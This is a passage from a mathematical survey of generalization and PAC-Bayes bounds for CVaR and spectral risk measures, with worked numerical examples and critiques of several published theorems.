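where ℛ is the expected Rademacher average and Λ is the steepest slope of φ over the relevant range. For CVaR, Λ is 1/α. For entropic risk it is e^γ, and for the ordinary mean it is 1. The excess risk of the empirical minimizer is at most twice the margin.

The proof again pairs each model with a threshold. Since random signs nearly cancel, the threshold adds only 1/√n to the Rademacher average. By the contraction principle, applying φ to the differences L − θ then multiplies the average by at most Λ. One observation can change the largest deviation by at most Λ/n, so this deviation stays close to its expected value.

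This argument uses only the slope of φ and the range of the losses, not the fact that the excess over VaR is zero for most observations. The bound is therefore of order 1/(α√n), even though bounded losses permit 1/√(αn). The next table shows the difference on the running example at α = 0.01, and on a sample ten times as large with the same proportions. All certificates have 95% confidence, and the empirical CVaR is 0.28 throughout.

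| Upper bound on CVaR for the best of 1,000 models | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 11.6 (vacuous) | 3.9 (vacuous) |
| Mhammedi and colleagues, δ split among models | 1.10 (vacuous) | 0.41 |
| Binomial bound with θ = 0.2 chosen in advance, δ split among models | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Lee and colleagues' bound becomes informative here at about 2.5 million observations. It has an advantage for classes too large to count, where splitting δ is impossible.

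Two earlier results from the same year concern CVaR alone. Lee and colleagues report that Curi and colleagues (*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*) first proved a guarantee for finite classes and later extended it to classes of finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, and that Soma and Yoshida (*Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*) needed additional smoothness assumptions. Lee and colleagues claim that their own theorem improves on both. If so, both earlier bounds must grow at least as fast as 1/α as α shrinks.

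Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, apply similar tools to an adversary limited by the total divergence between the reweighted and original distributions, rather than by a cap of 1/α on each weight. They use a family of divergences indexed by k > 1. Their excess-risk bound shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/(2k)), which is n^(−1/4) for k = 2 and approaches n^(−1/2) as k grows. CVaR is the limiting case as k goes to infinity, provided the permitted divergence grows fast enough to keep the cap at 1/α. In that limit, the constants in their bound again contain 1/α outside the root.

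Lee and colleagues also bound how much training for CVaR can raise the average loss. The mean loss of the CVaR-trained model exceeds the best mean in the class by at most σ/(2α) plus terms that don't depend on α, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss for the model with the best mean. If that model has no loss, σ is zero and so is the σ/(2α) term. In the running example σ is 0.037, so at α = 0.01 this term alone is 1.8 and the bound is vacuous.

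These are worst-case bounds, and choosing a model by CVaR can be easier than choosing by the mean. Lee and colleagues compare a model that always has a loss of 0.5 with one whose loss is 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2 and 0 otherwise. The constant model has both the lower mean and the lower CVaR. With ε = 0.1 and 100 observations, comparing sample means gives the wrong choice or a tie about 18% of the time. Comparing empirical CVaR at α = 0.5 does so with probability below one in 60 million, because the variable model would need at most 25 losses of 1 when 55 are expected. This advantage depends on the safer model also having the lower mean loss.

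### Losses with no upper limit

Mulumudi and colleagues replace the upper limit on losses with a moment condition: for every model, the mean of L^(1+λ) is at most M, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The variance may be infinite if λ is less than 1. For a class of pseudo-dimension d, they state that the empirical minimizer has an excess CVaR of order

(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · ((d log n + log(1/δ))/n)^(λ/(1+λ)).

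The rate comes from capping losses at a level B and balancing the resulting bias against the sampling error. Capping lowers the mean of any model's loss by at most M/B^λ, and the variance of the capped loss can be as large as M·B^(1−λ). Raising B therefore reduces the bias but allows more variance. The best B grows as (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)), up to a logarithmic factor, and both errors then have the order shown.

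The bounds require large samples. The version for finite classes, which has explicit constants, needs about 720 million observations to guarantee an excess CVaR of at most 1 with 1,000 models, α = 0.01, M = 1, λ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. Matching lower bounds on the excess, discussed later, show that the factor 1/α is unavoidable under this moment condition.

### Why the factor is sometimes 1/√α and sometimes 1/α

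The two rates agree once we look at the losses inside the tail. About αn observations fall in the worst fraction α, so the error of their average is of order

√(S/(αn)),

where S is the mean squared loss within the tail. For losses between 0 and 1, S is at most 1 whatever α is, which gives 1/√(αn). If we know only that the mean squared loss over all cases is at most M, the whole of it may come from the tail. In that case S can be as large as M/α, and the error becomes

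√((M/α)/(αn)) = (1/α)√(M/n).

The same substitution works for other moments. With αn observations and a tail moment of M/α, the heavy-tailed rate is (M/α)^(1/(1+λ)) · (1/(αn))^(λ/(1+λ)). The exponents of α sum to −1, so the rate is proportional to 1/α for every λ.

The factor 1/α therefore has different causes in different theorems. For heavy-tailed losses, it reflects how much of the moment may lie in the tail, and no method can avoid it. In Lee and colleagues' bound, which assumes bounded losses, it is a by-product of the proof.

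A formula with 1/α can also give the smaller error. In the running example, the mean squared loss is 0.00136, all of it from the worst 1%, so S is 0.136. With n = 10,000, the formula gives an error of about 0.037, compared with 0.1 if we know only that losses don't exceed 1. Knowing the overall moment M helps bound the tail whenever M is below α.

### The error from estimating the threshold

CVaR requires an estimate of VaR, which ordinary averages don't. Mulumudi and colleagues separate the error this causes from the error in averaging the tail. For losses with no ties at VaR, they show that

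empirical CVaR − CVaR = (1/α) · (sample mean − true mean of (L − VaR)₊) + remainder,

with a limit on the remainder that holds for all models at once. The limit depends on an exponent κ ≥ 1 that describes how quickly probability accumulates around VaR: moving the threshold by a small u changes the exceedance probability by about u^κ. A loss with positive density at VaR has κ = 1. Ignoring logarithms, the remainder is at most of order (1/α) · n^(−(κ+1)/(2κ)), which is 1/(αn) when κ = 1.

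The remainder is small because VaR minimizes the expression in the formula, which is nearly flat near its minimum, so a small error in θ changes its value even less. For example, suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, n is 10,000 and α is 0.01. The estimated threshold is typically off by about 0.1, but this lowers the empirical CVaR by only about 0.005 on average, while the error in averaging the tail is typically about 0.14.

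Empirical CVaR is on average too low because it is computed with the threshold that minimizes its value on the sample. Lee and colleagues note the same bias for optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs) in general. The bias is unsafe because it understates the risk.

The rates derived by Mulumudi and colleagues don't support their claim that the threshold error is essential under heavy tails. The remainder from this error shrinks faster than 1/√n for every κ, while their bound on the tail-averaging error shrinks no faster than 1/√n, and more slowly when λ is below 1. The threshold error matters mainly in small samples with few losses near VaR, where the constants in the bound are large.

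The value of CVaR is also much more stable than the minimizing threshold. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can move this threshold by a fixed amount if there is too little probability near VaR. In the running example at α = 0.01, every θ from 0 to 0.2 minimizes the formula. One more severe loss would make 0.2 the only minimizer but raise the empirical CVaR just from 0.28 to 0.288.

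### Dependent and corrupted data

The proofs so far assume independent observations, but successive outputs in one long session are dependent because an early error can cause others. Mulumudi and colleagues consider sequences whose dependence fades exponentially with distance, a condition called β-mixing. They cut the sequence into blocks of length about log n, separated by gaps long enough to make the blocks nearly independent, and treat each block as one observation. The bound then has the same form as before, with n replaced by n/log n. For a million observations, n/log n is about 72,000.

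Their proof as written doesn't quite establish this. The cap B they choose does not balance the two errors, and the stated rate follows only if we use the variance of the capped losses, as in the independent case. Their definition also allows dependence to fade more slowly than exponentially with distance. In that case, the gaps become longer than the blocks, and the number of usable blocks falls below n/log n.

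Corrupted data can do more damage. Suppose all losses are 0, and someone changes 0.01% of them to 100. The mean squared loss is then only 1, but CVaR at α = 0.01 rises from 0 to 1. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that if the moment condition still holds, changing a fraction η of the distribution shifts CVaR by at most order (1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · η^(λ/(1+λ)), and that this bound is tight up to a constant factor.

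They also propose an estimator that tolerates corrupted observations of any size, by capping the losses and taking the median over blocks. Its error includes a term of the same form, where η is now the fraction of corrupted observations, and more data can't reduce this term. The method has to search a fine grid of models and thresholds, so they consider it practical only when the model has few parameters.

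### One observation can change the chosen model

Under heavy tails, a single loss can determine which model has the lowest empirical CVaR. Mulumudi and colleagues prove this with two models, A and B, where A has the lower true CVaR by a fixed margin. B is slightly worse than A on some inputs, but A has a loss of order n on a very rare kind of input. If the sample contains exactly one of these rare inputs, A's empirical CVaR rises above B's. If we replace that one observation with a harmless one, A's empirical CVaR is again lower than B's.

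The probability of such a sample is at least of order n^(−λ)/(log n)². It goes to zero slowly. With λ = 1/2, a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of ten, ignoring the logarithmic factor. The losses in the construction grow with n, so the result describes a sequence of problems, one for each sample size, rather than a single fixed task.

This result conflicts with the excess-CVaR bound in the same paper. In that bound, δ appears only inside a logarithm, so the probability of choosing a model that is worse by a fixed margin would have to shrink exponentially in n. The instability result shows that this probability can shrink as slowly as a power of n.

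A simple example shows the correct dependence on δ. Let model A have a loss of b with probability δ/n and 0 otherwise, where b is as large as the moment condition allows, b = (Mn/δ)^(1/(1+λ)). With probability of about δ, the sample contains one loss of b, and A's empirical CVaR becomes

b/(αn) = (1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ)) · δ^(−1/(1+λ)).

Suppose model B's loss is always slightly below this number. Minimising empirical CVaR then selects B, even though A's true CVaR is only δ times this number. For n large enough that B also meets the moment condition, the excess CVaR therefore grows as a power of 1/δ. With λ = 1/2 and δ = 0.001, this power of 1/δ equals 100, whereas the corresponding factor in the finite-class bound for two models is about 8.

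The paper's appendix shows where the argument fails. For the plain sample mean, it derives a term that is polynomial in 1/δ and grows with n, then replaces that term with the logarithmic form, which it describes as a known result. The proof for infinite classes bounds the capped losses but assumes that the model with the lowest uncapped empirical CVaR also minimizes the capped version, which need not be true. The appendix derives the logarithmic dependence only for a learner that minimizes the capped empirical CVaR, and setting the cap requires knowing M.

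The certificate for plain empirical CVaR survives, because a certificate fails only when the empirical value is too low. Capping can only lower a non-negative loss, so the plain sample mean is at least the capped one, and the capped one is rarely far below its expectation. For N models, the true CVaR therefore exceeds the empirical CVaR by at most the order of

(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (log(Nn/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

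with δ inside the logarithm. An enormous loss in the sample makes the estimate too high, which is safe for a certificate but can lead the learner to reject the best model.

The excess bound for the plain minimizer needs one more term, to cover the chance that the empirical CVaR of h* is far above its true CVaR. Because h* is a single fixed model, this term doesn't depend on N. It has the same order as the expression for b/(αn) above. With λ = 1/2, its factor δ^(−2/3) is about 7 at 95% confidence and 100 at 99.9%. Raising the confidence level therefore loosens a certificate only slightly, but it greatly loosens the guarantee that the learner has chosen nearly the best model.

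## Proofs for randomized and data-dependent models: PAC-Bayes bounds

A uniform bound has to hold for every model in the class, so its margin grows with the size of the class even if training never goes near most of it. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this. Their margin depends on how far training moves from a starting point that the developer fixed before seeing the data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the general name for guarantees that hold with high probability up to a small error.)

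The starting point is a probability distribution P over models, called the prior. Training turns it into a second distribution Q, the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between them:

KL(Q‖P) = average over models h drawn from Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

The divergence is zero when Q equals P. If P is uniform over N models and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln N, which is also how much ln(1/δ) grows when δ is split evenly among N models. A divergence of 10 corresponds to picking one of about 22,000 models, and a divergence of 100 to one of about 10⁴³. For neural networks, P and Q are usually normal distributions over the parameters with the same variance σ², and the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².

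Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, give the classical bound for average loss, which McAllester proved in 2003 and Maurer improved in 2004. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

average true loss ≤ average sample loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where both averages run over models drawn from Q. Maurer's result also has a stronger form. If q is the average sample loss and p the average true loss, then

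q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The difference is large when losses are small. With n = 60,000, KL = 10, δ = 0.05 and an average sample loss of 0.001, the square-root form gives an upper bound of 0.0136 on the true average loss, and the stronger form gives 0.0020.

### What CVaR means for a distribution over models

*User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2021) describes using a posterior either by letting the models vote or by drawing one at random. This distinction hardly matters for average loss, but for CVaR there are three cases to separate.

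- The developer combines the predictions of all the models. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the CVaR is at most the CVaR of the averaged loss, meaning the loss on each case averaged over Q.
- The developer draws one model and keeps it. The expected CVaR is then the average of the models' CVaRs.
- The system draws a new model for every input. Its CVaR is that of the pooled losses of all the models.

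The CVaR of the averaged loss is at most the average of the models' CVaRs because CVaR is convex. That average is at most the pooled CVaR because the minimization formula for the pooled CVaR uses one threshold for all models instead of the best threshold for each.

For example, suppose Q gives equal weight to two models, each with a loss of 1 on 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and the two never fail on the same case. The averaged loss is 0.5 on 2% of cases, so its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.5. But the CVaR of each model is 1, and so is the CVaR of the pooled losses.

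### The theorem of Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson

Mhammedi and colleagues proposed the first PAC-Bayes bound for CVaR. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, let δ be below 1/2 and n at least 2, and let Ĉ be the empirical CVaR of the averaged loss. Define

N = log₂(n/α), rounded up,

K = KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ),

ε = √(2 ln(N/δ)/(αn)) + ln(N/δ)/(3αn).

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

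average of the models' CVaRs ≤ Ĉ + √(27ĈK/(5αn)) + 2εĈ + 27K/(5αn).

As in the bound for a fixed model, the margin depends on αn, and CVaR appears inside the square root. Training for low CVaR tends to make Ĉ small, which shrinks two of the three margin terms. If Ĉ reaches zero, only the term 27K/(5αn) remains. Doubling the data halves this term, whereas it would reduce a bound of order 1/√(αn) by only 29%.

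Suppose n = 60,000, α = 0.01, Ĉ = 0.1 and the confidence level is 95%, so that δ = 0.025, αn = 600 and N = 23. If KL = 10, then K = 16.8. The square-root term is then 0.123, the term with ε is 0.031 and the last term is 0.151. Adding these to Ĉ gives a certificate of 0.405. Without Ĉ inside the root, the square-root term would be 0.39. If KL = 100, the last term is 0.96 and the certificate is 1.40, which is vacuous. At this sample size, the certificate is below 1 only if KL is below about 62.

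An earlier preprint by Mhammedi and colleagues has ln(N/δ)/(2αn) under the root in ε, which would lower the certificate for KL = 10 to 0.39. The published constant is the one that follows from Bennett's inequality, which they use at that step. Compared with the preprint's constant, it raises their certificates for a fixed model in the running example from 0.60 to 0.75 at n = 10,000 and from 0.35 to 0.37 at n = 100,000. For the best of 1,000 models at n = 100,000, the certificate rises from 0.41 to 0.46.

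### How the proof works

The proof turns CVaR into an ordinary mean and then applies the usual PAC-Bayes argument to that mean. It has four steps.

The proof uses an auxiliary variable Y = wL, where L is the model's loss and w denotes the worst-case weights from the uniform bound for bounded losses. The mean of Y is the model's CVaR, and the mean of Y² is at most CVaR/α, which is why CVaR appears inside the square root. Nobody can compute Y, because w depends on the unknown true distribution. For this reason, a reviewer of Mhammedi and colleagues' paper called the reduction a theoretical trick that would not be straightforward to use in training.

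Because the weights w don't average exactly 1 on the sample, the proof maximizes the weighted average loss over all weights between 0 and 1/α whose sample average is within ε of 1. By Bennett's inequality, w belongs to this larger set with high probability. Using the larger set adds a term |θ|ε to the minimization formula. For non-negative losses, the θ that minimizes the original formula lies between 0 and the empirical CVaR, so the new maximum is at most 1 + ε times the empirical CVaR.

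**The Donsker-Varadhan formula.** For any function g of the model,

average of g over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^g over P).

The inequality follows from rewriting the average of e^g over P as an average of e^(g − ln(Q/P)) over Q and applying Jensen's inequality. The proof sets g to ηn times the amount by which the true mean of Y exceeds its sample mean, minus a correction for the variance of Y. This correction ensures that the expected value of e^g over samples is at most 1 for every model. Because P doesn't depend on the sample, the average of e^g over P also has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this average is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. When it is, the average of g over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) for every posterior Q at once.

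Dividing by ηn leaves a divergence term of order K/(ηn) and a variance term of order η·CVaR/α. The best η balances them, making both of order √(CVaR·K/(αn)). Since this η depends on the posterior, and therefore on the data, the proof splits δ among the values η = α/2, α/4, α/8 and so on, which produces the ln(N/δ) term. Solving the resulting inequality for CVaR leaves only empirical quantities on the right.

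### A gap in the theorem, and a way round it

The theorem can't hold as stated. Its left side is the average of the models' CVaRs, while its right side uses the smaller CVaR of the averaged loss. If P and Q both give equal weight to the two models in the example that never fail together, the divergence is zero. As n grows, the right side then approaches 0.5, but the left side is 1. The error occurs where the proof combines its steps and multiplies the averaged loss by a single set of weights w, although each model has its own worst cases and therefore its own weights.

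The argument does work, with different constants, if we replace Ĉ with the average of the models' empirical CVaRs. Mhammedi and colleagues claimed two advantages over an older technique: a smaller empirical term, and a complexity term that shrinks with the empirical CVaR. The repaired bound keeps only the second advantage.

The classical bound already gives an upper limit on CVaR with explicit constants. For a fixed threshold θ, the excess (L − θ)₊ is an ordinary loss between 0 and 1 − θ, so the stronger form of the classical bound gives an upper limit on its average over cases and models. Dividing that limit by α and adding θ bounds the pooled CVaR, and therefore the other two quantities.

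Suppose the pooled empirical CVaR is 0.1 and fewer than 1% of the losses are above zero, with n, α and the confidence level as before. The average loss is then 0.001. With θ = 0 and KL = 10, the classical bound limits the true average to 0.0020 and CVaR to 0.20. If the losses are distributed differently but have the same empirical CVaR, the developer can split δ among the thresholds 0, 0.01, …, 0.10. One of these is at most 0.01 above the best threshold, so the bound on CVaR is at most 0.22. With KL = 100 it is at most 0.44, while the published theorem gives no useful bound.

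Mhammedi and colleagues note that their concentration inequalities for unbounded losses that are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential also lead to PAC-Bayes bounds. The factor 1/α is outside the square root in these bounds, as it is in the inequalities.

### Guarantees for one sampled model

Developers usually deploy a single model, and a bound on the average over Q allows some models to be much worse than the average. Disintegrated PAC-Bayes bounds apply to one model h drawn from Q after training. They replace the divergence with ln⁺(Q(h)/P(h)), the logarithm of the ratio at h, or zero if the logarithm is negative. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draws of both the sample and the model. In practice, the developer can compute the empirical CVaR of one model exactly, but would have to estimate an average over Q from many sampled models.

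Atbir and colleagues proved the first such bounds for risks other than the average loss. For CVaR over individual cases, their theorem states that the empirical CVaR of the sampled model differs from its expected value on a fresh sample of the same size by at most

(1/α) √( ( (1 + 1/λ) ln⁺(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2(λ + 1)/δ) ) / (2n) ),

where the developer chooses λ > 0 in advance. The proof starts from the fact that replacing one observation changes the empirical CVaR by at most 1/(αn).

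Empirical CVaR is too low on average, so its expected value on a fresh sample is below the true CVaR, and the theorem alone doesn't certify the true CVaR. For bounded losses, this downward bias is at most 1/(2√(αn)), or 0.02 in the example, because the auxiliary weights w have a variance of at most 1/α. Adding this amount to the theorem's bound gives a valid certificate.

The table compares the certificates for n = 60,000, α = 0.01, an empirical CVaR of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The columns give the divergence or, for the sampled model, the logarithm of the ratio. The bound for the sampled model uses λ = 1 and includes the bias correction.

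| Certificate for CVaR | 0 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mhammedi and colleagues, as published (not valid in general) | 0.27 | 0.405 | 1.40 (vacuous) |
| Classical bound with eleven thresholds | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Atbir and colleagues, one sampled model | 0.72 | 1.55 (vacuous) | 4.25 (vacuous) |

Atbir and colleagues describe their bound as asymptotically tighter than that of Mhammedi and colleagues because, for fixed α, it lacks the slowly growing term ln N. That term is only 3.1 here, while having 1/α outside the root rather than inside makes the root term ten times larger.

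### CVaR over named subgroups

Most of the theory in Atbir and colleagues concerns a different risk. The developer divides the data into G subgroups in advance, for example by class label, and gives each a reference weight, such as its share of the data. The risk is the highest weighted average of the subgroups' mean losses that an adversary can reach by changing these weights. The adversary cannot raise any subgroup's weight by more than a factor of 1/α, and the divergence of the new weights from the reference weights may not exceed β. The divergence can be any f-divergence, which is the average, under the reference weights, of f(new weight / reference weight), where f is convex and f(1) = 0.

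They call the result a constrained f-entropic risk measure. Removing the limit on total divergence gives CVaR over subgroups, while removing the cap of 1/α gives the wider family of risks to which Mhammedi and colleagues had hoped to extend their proof. An optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) instead subtracts the divergence from the reweighted loss as a penalty. CVaR belongs to both families because its only constraint is the cap.

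For a single model drawn from Q, their bound on this risk has the margin

√( average over subgroups of (ln⁺(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2G√n_A/δ)) / (2αn_A) ),

where n_A is the number of observations in subgroup A and the average uses the reference weights. If these weights are the subgroups' shares of the sample, the margin is of order √(G/(αn)), ignoring logarithms. It becomes vacuous when every observation is its own subgroup, which is why individual cases need the separate theorem above.

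The proof first bounds the mean loss of every subgroup simultaneously by splitting δ among them. It then uses the cap of 1/α to bound the reweighted average. This second step loosens the result unnecessarily, because applying the risk measure directly to the subgroups' upper limits never gives a worse bound. With 60,000 observations in ten equal subgroups, α = 0.1 and a log-ratio of 10, the published margin is 0.13, while the subgroup limits have a margin of 0.041. Lowering α to 0.01 widens the published margin to 0.41, even though the risk stays the same because the reweighting can already put all the weight on the worst subgroup at α = 0.1.

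Their version for an average over Q has the same gap as the theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues. The counterexample is two models that each fail on a different subgroup. The bound is correct if its left side is the risk of the averaged loss.

A low CVaR over subgroups doesn't imply a low CVaR over individual outputs. Suppose the 10,000 outputs of the running example fall into ten subgroups of 1,000, each with one severe failure and nine mild ones. Every subgroup has a mean loss of 0.0028, so CVaR over subgroups is 0.0028 for every α. CVaR over individual outputs at α = 0.01 is 0.28, a hundred times as high. Even if all the failures fell in one subgroup, its mean loss would be only 0.028, because its other 900 outputs are harmless.

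A guarantee for the worst individual outputs implies the subgroup guarantee at the same α when the reference weights match the data, because reweighting subgroups is a special case of reweighting individual outputs. The subgroup guarantee is easier to obtain because it concerns a few ordinary averages over sets fixed in advance, while the set of worst outputs differs for every model. It suits a developer worried about poor service to a known population, but it offers little protection against rare failures scattered across all populations. Atbir and colleagues report that their subgroup bound gave the smallest values in their experiments at small α, but it also bounds a smaller quantity.

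### Training a model on its own bound

Because a PAC-Bayes bound depends only on the sample, the prior and the posterior, a developer can minimize the bound itself. Atbir and colleagues call this a self-bounding algorithm, since it returns a model together with its certificate. Their version works as follows:

1. Split the training data into two halves. Train a network on one half for low risk and centre the prior on its parameters.
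2. Start the posterior at the prior. For each batch from the other half, draw a model from the posterior, compute its empirical risk and its bound, and move the posterior's centre in the direction that lowers the bound.
3. After the last pass, draw one model from the posterior and return it.

The prior can be learned from half the data if the bound is computed on the other half. This reduces the divergence, because the posterior starts close to a good model. However, it also halves the number of observations available for the bound, which matters when α is small. With 60,000 observations, 30,000 remain for the bound, and only 300 of these are expected to fall in the worst 1%.

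Their implementation doesn't keep the halves fully separate, because it trains priors with three learning rates and uses the second half to choose among them. Splitting δ among the three priors would restore the guarantee and add about 1.1 to the log-ratio term. If the choice among the 20 training epochs also used the second half, there would be 60 candidates, and splitting δ among them would add about 4.1.

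The settings also keep the posterior very close to the prior. With a variance of 10⁻⁶, shifting the posterior's centre by just 0.0045 produces a divergence of 10. The Adam optimizer moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, which is 10⁻⁸ in this stage. With 5,000 observations, ten passes in batches of 256 make 200 steps. For a network with about 17,000 parameters, close to the size they use, these steps produce a divergence of only about 0.03. The returned model is therefore practically a random draw from the prior, and its certificate is close to what the developer would get by testing the first network on held-out data.

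## Proofs for other tail weightings: spectral and rank-weighted risks

CVaR gives the same weight to every loss in the worst fraction α and no weight to the others. A developer may prefer a weight that keeps rising towards the worst case, and spectral risks allow this. Acerbi introduced them in finance in 2002.

Let q(u) be the u-quantile of the loss, so that VaR at tail level α is q(1 − α). A spectral risk is

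∫ (from 0 to 1) s(u) q(u) du,

where the weight function s is never negative, never decreases and integrates to 1. A constant weight of 1 gives the mean. CVaR has a step weight, which is 0 up to u = 1 − α and 1/α beyond it. Machine-learning papers also use the names L-risk and rank-weighted risk, often for a wider class in which the weight may fall as well as rise.

On a sample, the risk is a weighted sum of the sorted losses L₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ L₍ₙ₎. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, write it as

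Σ σᵢ L₍ᵢ₎, where σᵢ = ∫ (from (i−1)/n to i/n) s(u) du.

A common shortcut sets σᵢ to s(i/n)/n. In the running example at α = 0.001, this puts a weight of 1/10 on eleven losses instead of ten, and the result is 1.02, which is more than the largest possible loss. This error shrinks as n grows, but a related one does not. Khim, Leqi and colleagues define the risk on the true distribution as the mean of L · s(F(L)), where F is the distribution function, in *Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning* (2020). When losses tie, this formula gives every tied loss the weight of the highest rank among them. If we treat the 10,000 outputs as the full distribution, it gives 2.8 at α = 0.001, where CVaR is 1. The formula is correct only for continuous losses, which Holland and Haress assume explicitly in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses* (2021).

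### A smooth weight on the running example

One smooth choice is s(u) = r·u^(r−1), which gives the risk statisticians call the extremile. When r is a whole number, the extremile is the expected largest loss among r independent outputs. With r = 100, the weight is 100 at the worst case, as it is for CVaR at α = 0.01, but it falls to 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.003 at the 90th.

We again treat the 10,000 outputs as the full distribution. A batch of 100 draws contains a severe output with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095, and contains mild outputs but no severe ones with probability 0.539. The expected worst loss is 0.095 + 0.2 × 0.539 = 0.203, compared with a CVaR of 0.28. CVaR can't be smaller than the expected worst loss, because by the dual form it is the largest mean that weights of up to 1/α can produce, and the expected worst loss is one such mean.

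The risk under the smooth weight also depends on how losses vary within the tail. Suppose a second system has a loss of 0.28 on 100 outputs and 0 on the rest. Its CVaR at α = 0.01 is also 0.28, but its expected worst loss in 100 outputs is only 0.178.

For losses between 0 and 1 there is a second formula that makes the proofs easier. Let g(p) be the total weight on the worst fraction p of cases. Then

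spectral risk = ∫ (from 0 to 1) g(P(L > t)) dt.

For CVaR, g(p) is min(1, p/α), and for the extremile it is 1 − (1 − p)^r. If the loss is either 0 or 1, the spectral risk equals g(p), where p is the failure rate.

### Every spectral risk is a mixture of CVaRs

We can build any nondecreasing weight function by stacking steps, each a constant multiple of some CVaR's weight function. A spectral risk is therefore a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail levels, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If s is smooth, the density of the mixture at level a is a · s′(1 − a), and the remaining weight, s(0), goes to the ordinary mean. For the extremile with r = 100, the mixture's average level is about 0.02, with about 26% of its weight at levels below 0.01 and 0.5% below 0.001.

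Since each CVaR is coherent, so is their average. The mixture also turns bounds on CVaR into bounds on spectral risk. In the basic uniform bound D/α for empirical CVaR, the largest error D in the mean excess doesn't depend on α, so the bound holds for all tail levels at once. The error of the spectral risk is then at most D times the average of 1/α over the mixture. Each CVaR in the mixture adds its share of 1/α to the weight at the worst case, so this average is exactly s(1), the largest weight. Hence

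error of the spectral risk ≤ s(1) · D.

The largest weight plays the part that 1/α plays for CVaR.

The better rate for bounded losses carries over too. For a class of pseudo-dimension d, the margin of order √((d log n + log(1/δ))/(αn)) rests on one event that covers all exceedance probabilities, and so all α. The average of 1/√α over the mixture is at most √s(1), which gives a margin of order

√(s(1) · (d log n + log(1/δ))/n).

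### Two results that depend on the shape of the weight

Khim and colleagues published the first uniform convergence bounds for rank-weighted risks in general. They assume bounded losses and a class of models whose exceedance events have finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. If the weight function is Lipschitz (has bounded slope), their error bound is of order 1/√n. For weights that may jump, such as CVaR's, they prove only a bound of order n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data instead of four.

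This slower rate comes from their proof, which covers the jumps with a grid whose resolution can't be finer than n^(−1/4). In simulations with logistic and linear regression, Khim and colleagues found similar convergence for all the weightings they tried, including CVaR at α = 0.1. They left open whether a faster rate holds for weights with jumps, and the mixture argument shows that it does when the weights are nondecreasing.

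*Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization* (Maurer, Paudice and colleagues, 2020) gives an identity that covers the remaining cases. Let K(u) be the total weight on quantiles up to u. For continuous losses with distribution functions F₁ and F₂, the difference between their rank-weighted risks is the signed area between K(F₁) and K(F₂). The slope of K is at most the largest weight, so the risks of two losses between 0 and 1 differ by at most that weight times the largest gap between F₁ and F₂. This step doesn't require the weight to be Lipschitz or even monotone. Under the assumptions of Khim and colleagues, the gap is of order 1/√n, and so is the error for every bounded weight, apart from a rounding term of order 1/n for the shortcut version.

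Maurer and colleagues wanted clustering methods that ignore outliers, so their weights fall to zero for the largest losses, which are the ones that matter for tail risk. A weight that ignores the worst 1% would give a risk of 0 in the running example. However, one of their theorems allows any bounded Lipschitz weight, including weights that increase with the loss. The theorem's complexity term, which accounts for the size of the model class, grows with the weight's steepest slope as well as its maximum. For the extremile with r = 100, the maximum is 100 and the steepest slope is 9,900, so this term is about a hundred times too large.

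### One bound for the whole loss distribution

The bounds so far are usually stated for one risk at a time. *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (Leqi, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds the error of the empirical loss distribution for every model and every threshold at once. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and every estimated exceedance probability is within ε of its true value, then any risk of the form ∫ g(P(L > t)) dt is off by at most ε times the steepest slope of g, which is again the largest weight. Similar bounds hold for the variance and for optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs).

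This lets a developer choose the risk measure or the tail level after seeing the test results without invalidating the certificate. With a bound for a single α, a developer who tried several levels and reported the most favorable one would have to split δ among them.

The same idea works on a small scale with exact binomial bounds. Suppose the developer fixes the thresholds 0 and 0.2 before the test and splits δ = 0.05 between them. With 100 and 10 losses above the thresholds, P(L > 0) is at most 0.01215 and P(L > 0.2) at most 0.00184. Exceedance probabilities fall as the threshold rises, so every spectral risk is at most

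0.2 · g(0.01215) + 0.8 · g(0.00184).

The certificates in the table all hold together with 95% confidence.

| Risk | Largest weight | Measured | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.0028 | 0.0039 |
| Expected worst of 100 outputs | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| CVaR at α = 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 (vacuous) |

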